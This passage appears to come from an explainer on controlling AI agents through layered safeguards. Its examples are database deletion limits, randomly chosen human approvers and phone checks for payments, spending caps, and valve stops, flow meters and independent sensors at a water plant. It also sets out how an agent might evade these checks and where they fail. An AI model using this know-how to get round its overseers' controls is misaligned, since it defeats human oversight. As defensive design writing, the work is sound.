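The remaining danger is deleting a database that someone uses only once a quarter. The unplugged backup should cover this case if staff keep the backup long enough. Emergencies hardly ever require faster deletion. If a database is leaking personal information, disconnecting it stops the leak, and the company can destroy the data two days later. The enforcement point should also count deleted tables and rows, so that an agent can't empty the database piece by piece.

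The agent prepares the payment, but a separate program with no AI in it sends the money. The system picks three approvers at random from a roster of eight, and any refusal is final. If something misleads all three at once in 5% of cases, they approve about 6.3% of fraudulent payments. One approver also phones the supplier on a number already on file. If the call exposes 90% of those frauds, about 0.6% get through.

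Whether to add a delay depends on the warning signs. Suppose each hour of delay costs $20, and people could discover half of the remaining frauds in 12 hours on average. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, the delay formula gives a wait of zero, because the approvals and the call have already removed most of the risk. If the supplier's bank details have just changed and one such request in 20 is fraudulent, the best wait is about six hours.

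The security module keeps its own running total, so even an attacker who fooled everybody could take no more than $3 million a week. Raising that limit should require five of the eight approvers and a two-day wait. In an emergency, five approvers can skip the six-hour wait, but nobody can skip the call or exceed the module's limit. These safeguards don't help if a genuine supplier confirms the invoice by phone but never delivers the goods.

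Suppose an agent at a treatment plant adjusts a valve 200 times a day to release clean water into a river. Nobody could usefully approve each adjustment. Fully open, the valve releases 100 litres a second, but a mechanical stop limits it to 10. That could still add up to 864,000 litres a day, so a separate flow meter closes the valve after 200,000. The valve also closes if any two of three acidity sensors, which the agent doesn't use, detect a problem.

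If the agent tried to release bad water ten times a year and the valve stuck open 1% of the time, the river would be polluted about once a decade. The sensors would add little to this risk, since at least two of the three would miss the bad water only 0.03% of the time. A second valve on the same pipe would reduce the rate to about once in 250 years if the two valves stuck independently, and the sensors would then be the weaker part. They would still miss any poison that doesn't change the water's acidity.

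A larger release needs one person in the control room to check the water and another at the valve to unlock the stop. A siren must then sound for ten minutes to warn anyone downstream. In heavy rain, keeping the valve shut could make the tank overflow, so the plant needs an overflow pipe that can carry water to a spare basin without power or permission. An operator at the valve can also break a seal and turn a handwheel. This bypasses the mechanical stop and the daily limit, but the acidity sensors can still close the second valve. The agent gets control back only after two people have refitted the stop and replaced the seal.
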